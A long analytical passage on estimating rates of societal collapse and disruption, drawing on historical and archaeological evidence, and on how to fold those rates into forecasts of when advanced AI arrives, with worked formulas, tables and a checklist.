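India's railways provide some of the best evidence that trade relieves famine. *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2010) compares Indian districts before and after the railway arrived. Before the railway, a year of poor rain often brought famine and many deaths. Afterward, similar shortages of rain killed far fewer people. But trade moves food toward buyers, so it protects a region only while the people there can pay.

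A pool of regions also protects its members only if their bad years come at different times. Suppose that each region's harvest varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two regions is ρ. The average harvest of *n* regions then has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If ten regions share their shocks equally and those shocks are uncorrelated, the standard deviation each region faces falls from σ to 0.32σ, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the correlation between regions is 0.5, it falls only to 0.74σ, a reduction of about a quarter.

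Tainter describes a society that seems to have run into this problem. In the San Juan Basin of the American Southwest, communities around Chaco Canyon sent surplus food to a regional network in good years and received food in bad ones. At first the network grew stronger as it added places with different weather, but later members increasingly had the same resources as existing ones, so it protected people less well. Communities in the most productive areas withdrew, and within a few decades Chacoan society collapsed.

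Integration also spreads knowledge. Mycenaean writing disappeared with the palaces because few people outside their administrations used it. Today, many countries hold copies of most scientific knowledge, so a regional collapse would destroy little of it. The skills that chipmakers learn on the job are an exception, because workers in only a few places have them.

Outside help is another protection that has worked on a large scale. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States sent western Europe about $13 billion to help it recover from the Second World War, which it could do because the war had not damaged American factories. Roman adds that catastrophes rarely cover enough territory to cause widespread collapse. He doubts that even a solar flare, an asteroid impact or a series of volcanic eruptions would necessarily bring down global society, though he thinks the outcome would depend on how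 fragile that society already was.

### What happened in 2008 and in the pandemic

Homer-Dixon and colleagues use the crises of 2008 and 2009 as their main case because the shocks to finance, energy and food came close together. The damage spread quickly. World trade fell by about 12% in 2009, far more than world output. The price of rice roughly tripled between late 2007 and the spring of 2008, partly because India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales abroad to protect their own consumers. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' efforts to shield their domestic markets together accounted for about 45% of the increase in the world price.

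But no state collapsed because of the financial crisis. Iceland's three largest banks failed within about a week in October 2008, and the International Monetary Fund and other countries lent it money. The US Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks. China's economy still grew by about 9% in 2009, so demand continued in one of the world's largest markets. World trade had returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of 2010. The crisis supports the claim that integration spreads damage, but it also shows that enough of the world can remain healthy to help the rest.

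Covid-19 was closer to a common shock. Air travel had grown from 2 billion passengers a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, as Arnscheidt and colleagues note, and the virus reached nearly every country within months. By April 2020 the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods. A shortage of chips from Asia later caused a shortage of new cars in the United States.

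Integration also sped up the response. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, which let companies in other countries start designing vaccines immediately, and the first of these were in use outside clinical trials by December. When a severe wave struck India in the spring of 2021, dozens of countries sent oxygen equipment and other aid. At the same time India, which was supposed to supply vaccines to many poorer countries, stopped most of its vaccine exports. Countries could help each other because their waves came at different times, but not when the helper was in trouble too. This is the effect Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe, though on a much smaller scale than a collapse.

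Neither event was severe enough to test the worst case, so researchers have had to simulate it, mostly for food. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues, in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (2020), modeled a war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Food stocks and trade could make up for most of the lost harvest in the first year, but the losses continued. By the fifth year, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people had at least a fifth less maize and wheat. Florian Jehn and colleagues, in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), modeled a larger shock of 37 million tonnes. Most countries lost at least half of their food imports, mainly because the cooling did so much damage in the countries that export the most.

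These models fit the ladder example, since trade helps until a shock is too large or lasts too long. But they estimate food supplies and don't show which governments would fall. They also leave open how much people would adapt, for example by eating grain that now feeds animals. They are good evidence that some shocks could overwhelm trade, but they don't show how often such shocks occur.

### Ten regions and a common shock

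A simple example shows how much the tail depends on shared risk. Suppose the world has ten regions, and each has a 0.4% chance of failing in any year, close to the premodern rates for the end of a state. If the regions fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰ = 3.9%

The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.004¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴, which is zero for practical purposes.

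Now suppose that a tenth of each region's hazard is a common shock that brings down all ten at once. The common shock has a yearly chance of 0.04%, and each region keeps a separate hazard of 0.36%. The chance that at least one region fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.0036)¹⁰ = 3.6%

and all ten fail together in 0.04% of years, or about once in 2,500. The expected number of regional failures stays at about four per century in both cases.

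| Share of each region's hazard that is common | Chance per year that some region fails | Chance per year that all ten fail | Chance that all ten fail within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.004% (once in 25,000 years) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.04% (once in 2,500 years) | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 0.2% (once in 500 years) | 4.9% |
| All | 0.4% | 0.4% (once in 250 years) | 9.5% |

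Every row has about four regional failures per century, so even a long list of state endings can't by itself show which row describes the world. The dates of the endings are more useful, because a large common share would make them cluster. But premodern dates show only how connected the premodern world was.

Integration can also lower the average risk while raising the risk of the worst outcome. Suppose that trade and outside aid cut the separate hazard of each of ten regions from 0.4% to 0.15% a year, but the new connections add a common hazard of 0.05% a year. Each region's total hazard halves to 0.2%, and the expected number of failures falls from four per century to two. Yet all ten regions now fail together about once in 2,000 years, which would almost never have happened before integration.

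A cascade can have nearly the same effect as a common shock. If the regions otherwise fail independently, but each failure has a 1% chance of bringing down all the others, then all ten fail in about 0.04% of years. Past failures that did not spread are only weak evidence about cascades. If twenty regional failures in a row stayed regional, the chance that the next one spreads could still be as high as 14%, since a run of twenty would then have a probability of about 5% (0.86²⁰).

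If all the work toward an AI milestone takes place in one region, only that region's total hazard affects the date, whether or not the same shocks also strike elsewhere. Recovery depends heavily on how much of the hazard is shared with other regions, because that determines whether anyone outside is left to help.

### Why history cannot settle the size of the common shock

There has been only one global civilization, and it is young. If we date it from 1945, it has lasted 81 years without a collapse. The highest constant hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run comes from

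exp(−81h) = 0.05, so h = 3.7% a year

The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to 3.7% a year. Dating global civilization from 1500 lowers the upper limit only to 0.57%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 0.04% in the example, we would need about 7,500 years without a global collapse. If risk rises with age, as Scheffer and colleagues found for premodern states, the absence of a global collapse since 1945 is even less reassuring about coming centuries.

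Gott's argument doesn't help much either, because for a system that has lasted 81 years, it gives 95% confidence that the system will last between 2 and about 3,200 more years. A forecaster could instead look at smaller connected systems, such as the Late Bronze Age Mediterranean, but there are only a few, and none had nuclear weapons or modern medicine.

Near misses are more common than collapses, but to estimate the rate of nuclear war from them, we need the chance that a near miss leads to war. Kemp writes that the world has come close to nuclear war at least a dozen times since the invention of the atom bomb, or about 0.15 times a year. If 1% of near misses lead to war, the rate of war is 0.15% a year, and if 5% do, it is 0.74%. We can't tell from the record which is closer, since none of these near misses became a war.

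Survivorship is also a problem, especially for extinction. Suppose a yearly extinction risk of 0.01% and one of 1% seem equally likely. The chance of surviving 81 years is 99% under the lower risk and 44% under the higher one, so Bayes' rule would normally raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to about 69%. But anyone who does this calculation will find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk was, because extinction would leave nobody to do it. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk. Others reply that we are more likely to exist now if the risk was low, which restores the usual calculation. The dispute matters less for a collapse that leaves survivors, because some of them could record it. It still matters if a collapse would leave far fewer people or destroy the institutions that keep records.

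### How the assumed shape drives long-run estimates

Researchers can still model the hazard, but the result depends on the model. Sepulveda-Jimenez deliberately demonstrated this in a 2026 paper. He asked how likely human civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He calls the question ill-posed, and he answered it under different assumptions about how the hazard behaves.

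In a "time of perils" model, the risk is high for a limited period and then falls. In a second model, a Markov chain, civilization moves at random between conditions that carry different risks. In a third, the risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop. The analysis used forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from a tournament of experts and superforecasters. The natural background risk was the only rate in the analysis identified from direct evidence. It has an upper limit because humans have existed for so long.

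The median probability ranged from about 1% to about 49% depending on the model's structure, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one model. He also included a parameter for how closely extinction forecasts track the kind of collapse he modeled. The data barely changed his initial assumption about that parameter, so more extinction forecasts of the same kind would do little to settle the question.

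For comparison with the other rates, 1% and 49% over 1,000 years correspond to constant hazards of about 0.001% and 0.067% a year. These averages hide when the risk falls, which matters most for AI. If a 1% risk all falls within the next century, the hazard during that century is 0.01% a year, ten times the average. A thousand-year probability is therefore little help in estimating the risk over the next two decades unless its author explains how the risk is spread over time.

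*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilizations through collapse and recovery over a thousand years, and its results also depend on the scenario. The researchers varied the inputs that people could control in seven collapse-prone scenarios. Outside hazards mattered most in the one scenario where they caused most of the collapses, rather than resource depletion. Modelers will tend to find that resources and complexity matter if they start from Tainter's view of collapse, and that outside shocks matter if they start from nuclear war.

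### A rule for choosing a range

Since the evidence can't identify one rate, a forecaster should use separate ranges for the failure of a particular region and for failure everywhere.

For a particular region, the starting estimate is the corrected rate of collapse, about 0.1% a year if a quarter of past state endings were collapses. Outside help could plausibly halve this rate and imported shocks could double it, which gives a range of 0.05% to 0.2%. The factor of two is a judgment, but the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic give no reason to move the rate in only one direction.

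The annual rate of failure everywhere can be estimated by multiplying the central regional rate by the share of the hazard that is common to all regions. A share of 1% is reasonable for someone who thinks that help will nearly always be available somewhere, and 50% for someone who finds Kemp and Manheim persuasive. These shares give rates of 0.001% and 0.05% a year, and a share of 10% gives 0.01%. Over 25 years, the chance of a global collapse is then about 0.03% to 1.2%.

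Steinhardt estimates a 0.2% chance each year of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which allows a rough check on the global range. Between one in 200 and one in four such events would have to cause a global collapse to produce that range. A forecaster who finds either end implausible should change the common share, not the regional rate.

Threats that are estimated separately, such as a war over Taiwan, should stay out of both ranges, because including them would count them twice. If the forecast is nearly the same at both ends of a range, the exact rate doesn't matter. Otherwise it's better to report both results than to average them, because an average would hide the assumption behind the difference.

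## Combining disruption rates with a forecast of AI arrival

Before adding a disruption rate to an AI forecast, a reader has to know whether the forecast already accounts for disruption. Some forecasters include it, some exclude it, and others don't say.

### What current forecasts assume

Surveys of AI researchers have excluded disruption from their forecasts at least since *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the latest large survey as of early 2026 was the one Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents how likely a world without major disruption was.

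LEAP's published question about AGI doesn't mention disruption. A panelist who expected a great war could have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI this century, forecast a later date, or ignored the war, and the published medians don't show how many did each.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that changed its approach in August 2026. Its earlier documents implied that its forecast dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if work goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. Its dates therefore don't account for delays caused by regulation or war.

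The philosopher Toby Ord takes the other approach. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gives a median of 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He mentions that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, or a burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen among 14 common mistakes. His dates therefore seem to include disruption, though he gives no rate for it.

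| Forecast | Treatment of disruption | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Assumes none | Add the full hazard |
| LEAP | Does not mention it | Report the dates with and without an added hazard |
| AI Futures Project | Assumes the fastest feasible work | Add disruptions and deliberate slowdowns |
| Ord | Seems to include it | Add nothing |

### An early attempt to multiply in the risks

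Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, including separate odds for disruption. Their essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, was written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

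Three of the ten factors were the odds of avoiding a derailment:

- *War, 70%.* They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, with most of the risk from Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline at 75%. Together these give a 30% chance of derailment.
- *Pandemic, 90%.* They estimated an 18% chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 within twenty years, but expected most such pandemics to come too late, or to be too well contained, to matter. They allowed 5% for natural pandemics and 5% for engineered ones.
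- *Depression, 95%.* They assumed a 10% chance of a depression in twenty years and guessed that half of depressions would delay AI past the deadline. During the Great Depression, US patent applications fell by more than 40%, and they did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

Multiplying these odds gives a 60% chance of avoiding all three. Setting all three factors to 100% would have raised the final estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so disruption was not the main reason it was low. The technical steps lowered it more, especially the 16% chance that running costs would fall far enough.

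In the forum debate on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one critic called the argument "unreasonably conjunctive". The critic pointed out that a sum of five quantities can be above average even if some of the five are not, and that unusually good software could likewise make up for expensive hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout, which is the right way to multiply. This doesn't fully answer the critic, because a conditional probability still has to include every route by which a later step could succeed.

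Since 2023 there has been no war over Taiwan, no new pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 and no depression. AI has also advanced much faster than the essay suggested. LEAP's median answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of AGI that can do non-physical work, an easier milestone because it doesn't require robots. The 2043 forecast hasn't been resolved yet, but a probability below 1% now looks far too low.

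Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's treatment of delay is still useful because it counts an event as derailing a forecast for 2043 only if the delay is longer than the time to spare. A five-year delay that begins in 2030 matters if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2034. When they moved the deadline to 2100, they raised their probabilities of avoiding derailment to 90%, 95% and 98%, although the extra decades leave more time for wars and pandemics. They also advised anyone who expected AI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks.

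### The chance that AI arrives first

A forecaster who starts from a timeline without disruption can treat AI and disruption as two events, either of which may come first. Suppose that advanced AI arrives at a constant rate *a* per year and a disruption that would permanently stop the work arrives at a constant rate *h*. After *t* years, the chance that neither has happened is exp(−at) × exp(−ht). The chance that AI then arrives within the next short interval *dt* is *a* × *dt*. Adding up these chances over all future times gives

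P(AI first) = ∫₀^∞ a × exp(−(a + h)t) dt = a / (a + h)

If AI is nine times as likely as disruption to happen in any given year, it has a 90% chance of coming first.

Most forecasters publish a median time to arrival, *m*, rather than an annual rate, *a*. If the rate is constant, the chance that AI has arrived reaches 50% when exp(−am) = 0.5, so *a* = ln 2 / *m*. A median of five years means *a* = 13.9% a year, and a median of fifty years means 1.39%.

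Real forecasts don't have exactly constant rates, but some come close. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which were 4 and 24 years away at the time. With a constant rate and a 24-year median, the chance reaches 10% after 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected machines to match people at every task by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, which are 5 and 15 years from 2025. With a constant rate that gives 50% after 5 years, the figure reaches 90% after 16.6 years, close to the group's 15.

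The table shows the chance that AI arrives before a disruption, for four median arrival forecasts and three disruption rates. The lowest rate is the top of the range for failure everywhere, the middle one is slightly above the uncorrected rate at which premodern states ended, and the highest is the rate of events that kill 1% of humanity.

| Median arrival of AI without disruption | h = 0.05% a year | h = 0.5% a year | h = 2% a year |
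|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.6% | 96.5% | 87% |
| 12 years | 99.1% | 92% | 74% |
| 24 years | 98.3% | 85% | 59% |
| 50 years | 96.5% | 73% | 41% |

With a five-year median, AI has a strong chance of coming first even at the highest hazard. With a fifty-year median, the result depends almost entirely on the hazard. But the 2% column greatly exaggerates the danger, because it treats every disaster that kills 1% of humanity as the permanent end of AI development. The Second World War was such a disaster, and technology kept advancing through it. The figures in the 0.05% column are much easier to defend as estimates of a permanent stop.

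The wording of a survey question can affect the chance that AI arrives before a disruption as much as the hazard rate does. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely the milestone was by certain years, and the other half by what year it would have certain probabilities of being reached. The median forecast was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance that AI comes first is 80% for a 34-year median and 89% for a 17-year median.

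The simple formula also fails for a timeline with a long tail. In that case the forecaster should split the timeline into parts, multiply the probability *pᵢ* of each part by the chance of avoiding disruption until its typical date *tᵢ*, and add the results:

P(AI first) = Σ pᵢ × exp(−htᵢ)

Suppose a timeline about as broad as Ord's leaves out disruption and gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in about 2 years, 40% in about 7, 40% in about 35 and 10% in about 150. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance that AI arrives before a disruption is 0.099 + 0.386 + 0.336 + 0.047 = 87%, while the simple formula with the same 12-year median gives 92%. At 2% a year, the figures are 65% and 74%. A median alone doesn't show how much of the timeline falls in the distant years, which are the most exposed to disruption.

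### When a disruption only delays AI

Few disruptions would stop AI forever. Suppose instead that each disruption halts work for *D* years and that work then continues at the old rate. If AI needs *T* years of uninterrupted work, the expected number of disruptions in that time is *hT*, and the expected arrival date is

T + hTD = T(1 + hD)

With *h* = 2% and *D* = 10 years, waiting times are 20% longer on average. The delay is uneven, because most short timelines have no disruption and a few have a long one. The next table gives the dates by which AI has a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving if each disruption lasts ten years, about as long as research stalled in China during the Cultural Revolution and in Russia after 1991.

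| Timeline without disruption | Hazard per year | 50% chance of AI by | 90% chance of AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years | None | 5.00 years | 16.6 years |
| | 0.05% | 5.01 years | 16.7 years |
| | 0.5% | 5.08 years | 17.7 years |
| | 2% | 5.35 years | 21.0 years |
| Median of 50 years | None | 50 years | 166 years |
| | 0.05% | 50.2 years | 167 years |
| | 0.5% | 52.4 years | 175 years |
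| | 2% | 59.7 years | 200 years |

If the median forecast for AI's arrival is five years away, a 2% annual chance of disruption delays the median by only about four months but the 90% date by more than four years. Longer disruptions would push back only the later dates. If each lasted a century, as the recovery from some ancient collapses did, the median would still move by four months, because AI would arrive by the new median of 5.35 years only if no disruption came first. The 90% date would move from 17 years to about 106.

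In the previous table, where a disruption stopped AI permanently, a 2% hazard gave the fifty-year timeline a 59% chance that AI would never arrive. With ten-year delays instead, AI eventually arrives, and the median moves from 50 years to 60. Whether a disruption stops AI permanently or delays it by ten years changes this forecast far more than whether the hazard is 0.5% or 2%.

Many disruptions slow work without halting it, and a slowdown can be converted into a delay. For example, four years of research at half speed set AI back by two years. If a war over Taiwan caused that delay and had a 5% chance of happening each year, the middle of the range estimated earlier, it would make a five-year median about half a year later. The delay *D* can also be negative, as when a government at war spends heavily on AI and its chip supply survives.

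A forecaster can add up the expected delays from several kinds of disruption. Over the 24 years to the 2047 date, a war over Taiwan with a 5% yearly chance has a 70% chance of happening, and if it delays progress by two years, its expected delay is 1.4 years. A 1% yearly chance of an economic disaster that delays progress by one year adds 0.24 years, and a 0.2% yearly chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity and delays progress by ten years adds 0.48. The total is about two years, which moves the forecast from 2047 to about 2049. For a milestone two years away, the same inputs give an average delay of about three months.

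Corrections of this size are small compared with how much forecasters revise their own estimates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. For short timelines, new evidence about AI will usually matter more than a better estimate of *h*.

### Counting a disruption twice

A forecast based on a trend already includes any disruptions that happened while the trend was forming. For example, David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fits a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, a period that includes the Black Death, both world wars and the Great Depression. The model's median path reaches infinite output in 2047, which can't literally happen, but some forecasters treat the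 acceleration as indirect evidence about when AI might transform the economy. If they also adjust their forecasts for ordinary wars and depressions, they count those disruptions twice. The record contains no nuclear war or worldwide collapse, so they still have to account for those separately.

Recent AI trends, by contrast, include few disruptions. One way the AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder is by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Its evidence includes surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated a speedup of 1.25 times in September 2025 and about 4 times seven months later. Those seven months included the start of the war with Iran but almost no other disruption, so a forecaster can add nearly the whole hazard to the trend. Trends in computing power since 2022 fall in between, because they include the war in Ukraine and export controls on chips but no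 depression or attack on Taiwan.

Forecasters can also count disruptions twice if they add a disruption rate to a forecast that already makes a vague allowance for them. Lifland and Halstead both give somewhat later dates than their model produces, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". Their forecasts are conditional on nothing non-technical slowing the work, so this allowance should cover only mistakes in the model. A forecaster who makes the same adjustment without that condition may already be allowing for wars and recessions.

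Linked disasters can also be counted twice. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression, so the two should count as one event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this error in principle, because their 95% chance that a depression does not derail AI assumes that war and pandemic have not already done so.

### Using one country's rate for worldwide work

A state's risk of collapse affects the AI forecast only if its collapse would stop AI development. Suppose two countries could each reach the milestone alone, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, the corrected rate for one region. Over ten years, each has about a 1% chance of collapsing. If the risks are independent, the chance that both collapse is about 0.01%. If a tenth of each country's risk comes from shocks that would bring down both, the chance is about 0.1%. Using the single-country rate would overstate the chance that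 collapse stops development by a factor of ten to a hundred.

The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If American work stopped, Chinese laboratories would probably take longer than seven months to reach the point the American ones had reached, because they would no longer have American research to follow and would have little computing power. The group considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

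For chips, a forecaster could make the opposite mistake and understate the risk by averaging it over all chipmaking countries, because the most advanced production is concentrated in Taiwan. The forecast should use the hazard rate for the place whose loss would stop AI development, and that place differs between inputs.

### When AI raises the risk

The formula a/(a + h) assumes that the chance of disruption does not depend on AI. This is doubtful, because governments may fight over AI, and AI may cause accidents or help people cause disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a government that saw a rival close to AGI would fear for its exports and military power, and might attack while it still could. But allowing for AI changed their estimate only a little. They first leaned toward a 30% chance of an attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war, and ended at 40% for any severe war.

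In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord makes the more specific argument that China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States were close to a system that could neutralize China's nuclear weapons. The danger of a strike would then depend on how close AI seemed to be, and would be highest just before it arrived.

Researchers disagree about whether faster AI development would increase the risk of disruption. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy institute, includes three views. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, in which governments may misjudge one another, so faster progress could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues that rapid development leads companies to cut corners and could bring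 catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. James Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, which weakens the case for a first strike, but thinks it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Kreps's argument implies that a shorter race carries less total risk, but if Brundage is right, shortening the race may not reduce the total, because each year becomes more dangerous.

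Suppose the hazard of a permanent stop to AI development is normally 0.5% a year but rises to 5% in the last two years before AI arrives. This rise lowers the chance that AI comes first from 96.5% to 89% if the median arrival time is five years, and from 73% to 67% if it is fifty years. The loss is about the same because both timelines include the two high-risk years. A short timeline therefore reduces exposure to the background risk of collapse, but not to a danger that comes with AI.

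Surveys could help separate the risk of catastrophe from AI from the background risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a 2026 wave of LEAP, describes asking panelists how likely it is that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of humanity, and how likely it is that AI directly causes one. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives a rough background hazard. But panelists might disagree about whether to include a war between countries racing to build AI in the second answer, depending on what they mean by "directly".

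### Slow decline and the shrinking number of researchers

The hazards so far are all events with a date. A gradual decline in the number of researchers might never count as a disruption, but could still delay AI for a very long time. The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, so a falling population would slow innovation and eventually almost stop it. If advanced AI had not been developed by then, it might not arrive until small groups with many children, such as the Amish, had grown enough to replace the shrinking majority.

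Suppose that AI needs *W* years of research at today's level of effort, and that the number of researchers falls by a share *g* each year. After *t* years, the research done equals

(1 − exp(−gt)) / g

years at today's level. This total can never exceed 1/*g*. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to a hundred years at today's level. An AI milestone that needs 5 more years of work would arrive after 5.1 years, one that needs 50 would take 69, and one that needs more than 100 would never arrive. Charles Jones reached a similar result with a fuller economic model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), in which knowledge stops growing as the population shrinks.

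Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If progress needs a growing workforce, it could slow even before the workforce starts to shrink. China, South Korea and Taiwan, all important to chips or AI, already have falling populations.

Hanson's argument has good replies. Only about one person in a thousand does research for a living, so a country could offset a large fall in population by training a bigger share of its people as researchers. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would keep growing until the 2080s, which leaves decades to do this. The strongest reply is that AI is already doing some of the research. Hanson's worry therefore applies mainly if AI stops improving while it still needs a large human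 workforce.

The argument also matters only if AI arrives late. In Ord's timeline, AI has a 10% chance of taking more than a hundred years. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't recognize AGI before 2100. Slow decline could delay AI much further in those cases, but it has almost no effect on the median.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. *Which conditions come with the date?* Add a hazard if the forecaster assumed no disruption. If the forecaster doesn't say, calculate the result with and without one.
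2. *Does the disruption stop AI or delay it?* Ask for the length of the delay. A forecast that gives only a yearly chance of disaster treats a short recession and a permanent collapse alike.
3. *Where does the hazard apply?* Check that the work would stop if that country, region or factory were lost, and ask who else could continue it.
4. *What happened while the trend was forming?* Leave out the kinds of disruption that the data already contain, and add those that are missing.
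5. *Could one event appear under two headings?* Look for a war listed alongside the depression it would cause.
6. *Does the risk change as AI improves?* If the forecaster uses one rate throughout, try a higher one for the last two years before the milestone.
7. *How much probability lies beyond 2080?* If it is more than a few percent, ask what happens to the number of researchers.
8. *Is the correction larger than the other uncertainties?* A shift of four months means little if the forecaster moved the median by more than a year last quarter.
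9. *What would the date be if the disruption happened?* Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind because they connect a forecast to decisions. For example, a forecaster could give one date for AI if Taiwan's chip factories stop in 2028 and another if they keep running, along with the chance that they stop. A reader who disagrees about Taiwan can then replace that chance and keep the rest of the forecast.

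## How long past societies took to recover

In 1450, a century after the Black Death, England had fewer than half as many people as before the plague, but its laborers could buy roughly twice as much with their wages. Population, output, institutions and techniques recover at different speeds, and some do not fall at all. AI depends mainly on output and techniques, but archaeologists have traced population over far longer periods than either.

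### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared population declines in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. They had no population counts, so they tracked population using radiocarbon dates. A larger population leaves more charcoal, seeds and bones, so a period with many dated remains probably had more people. The team used more than 40,000 dates, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024).

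For each region, they fitted a curve of steady growth and looked for periods with fewer dates than chance variation around the curve would produce. They found 154 such downturns, with a median length of 98 years. The population measure fell by more than half in 34% of the downturns, and it was still below its starting level at the end of 86% of them.

The median of 98 years is how long downturns lasted, not how long populations took to recover. A downturn ended when the population measure came back within the expected range, even if the population was still smaller than before. Regaining the old level usually took longer, and often another downturn began first. Still, about 40% of the downturns ended with the population at 90% or more of its old level.

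Riris and colleagues scored each recovery by comparing the loss at the worst point with the loss that remained at the end. If the population measure starts at *b*, falls to *x* and ends the downturn at *e*, then

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

A score of 1 means full recovery by the end of the downturn, and 0 means none. A population that falls from 100 to 50 and ends at 80 scores 2 × 50 / (50 + 20) − 1 = 0.43. The median score was 0.64, so the typical population had regained about 78% of the people it had lost. The score is negative if a population ends above its old level by more than it had fallen, which happened in 11 downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean.

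Populations with frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in how well they resisted a downturn and 29% of the variation in recovery. Philip Riris, who led the research, thinks that either people learned from each shock, or groups with suitable tools and social arrangements survived and passed them on. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups, which may be how they became more resilient.

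But the way the team measured frequency may have produced part of this result. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's third downturn therefore counts as 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 10 if it lasted 300. This automatically makes short downturns look frequent, and a population has less time to shrink in a short downturn.

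The sample also leaves out studies that found no downturn, so it can't show how often populations came through a shock without shrinking. A drop in radiocarbon dates may also mean that people moved away, that fewer remains survived or that archaeologists dated fewer of them.

For forecasting, the most useful finding may be that 19% of downturns lasted more than 500 years. If every downturn had the same constant chance of ending each year, a median of 98 years would leave only about 3% lasting that long. Someone who used the median to estimate the average length, or the chance of a very long decline, would be much too optimistic.

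### The Roman west

The western Roman Empire's population took about a thousand years to return to its peak. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), reproduces Bruce Frier's population estimates for 164, just before the Antonine Plague. Gaul and Germany had about 9 million people then and regained that number around 1200. Spain and Portugal also recovered around 1200, and Italy around 1250. Devereaux warns that the dates are very approximate and the Black Death probably pushed many of these regions back below the Roman level.

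The eastern regions took even longer to recover, although the eastern empire survived. Greece regained its Roman-era population around 1650 and Egypt around 1850. Devereaux explains that much of the east was already densely settled in Roman times, so it had a higher level to regain, and that the largest medieval Islamic populations lived farther east, around cities such as Baghdad.

A population that has halved and then grows by 0.5% a year regains its old size in about 140 years, far less than the thousand years it took in western Europe. Devereaux argues that the population there settled at a lower, stable level because farming without Roman trade and specialization could feed fewer people. Most of the thousand years was therefore the time conditions took to improve.

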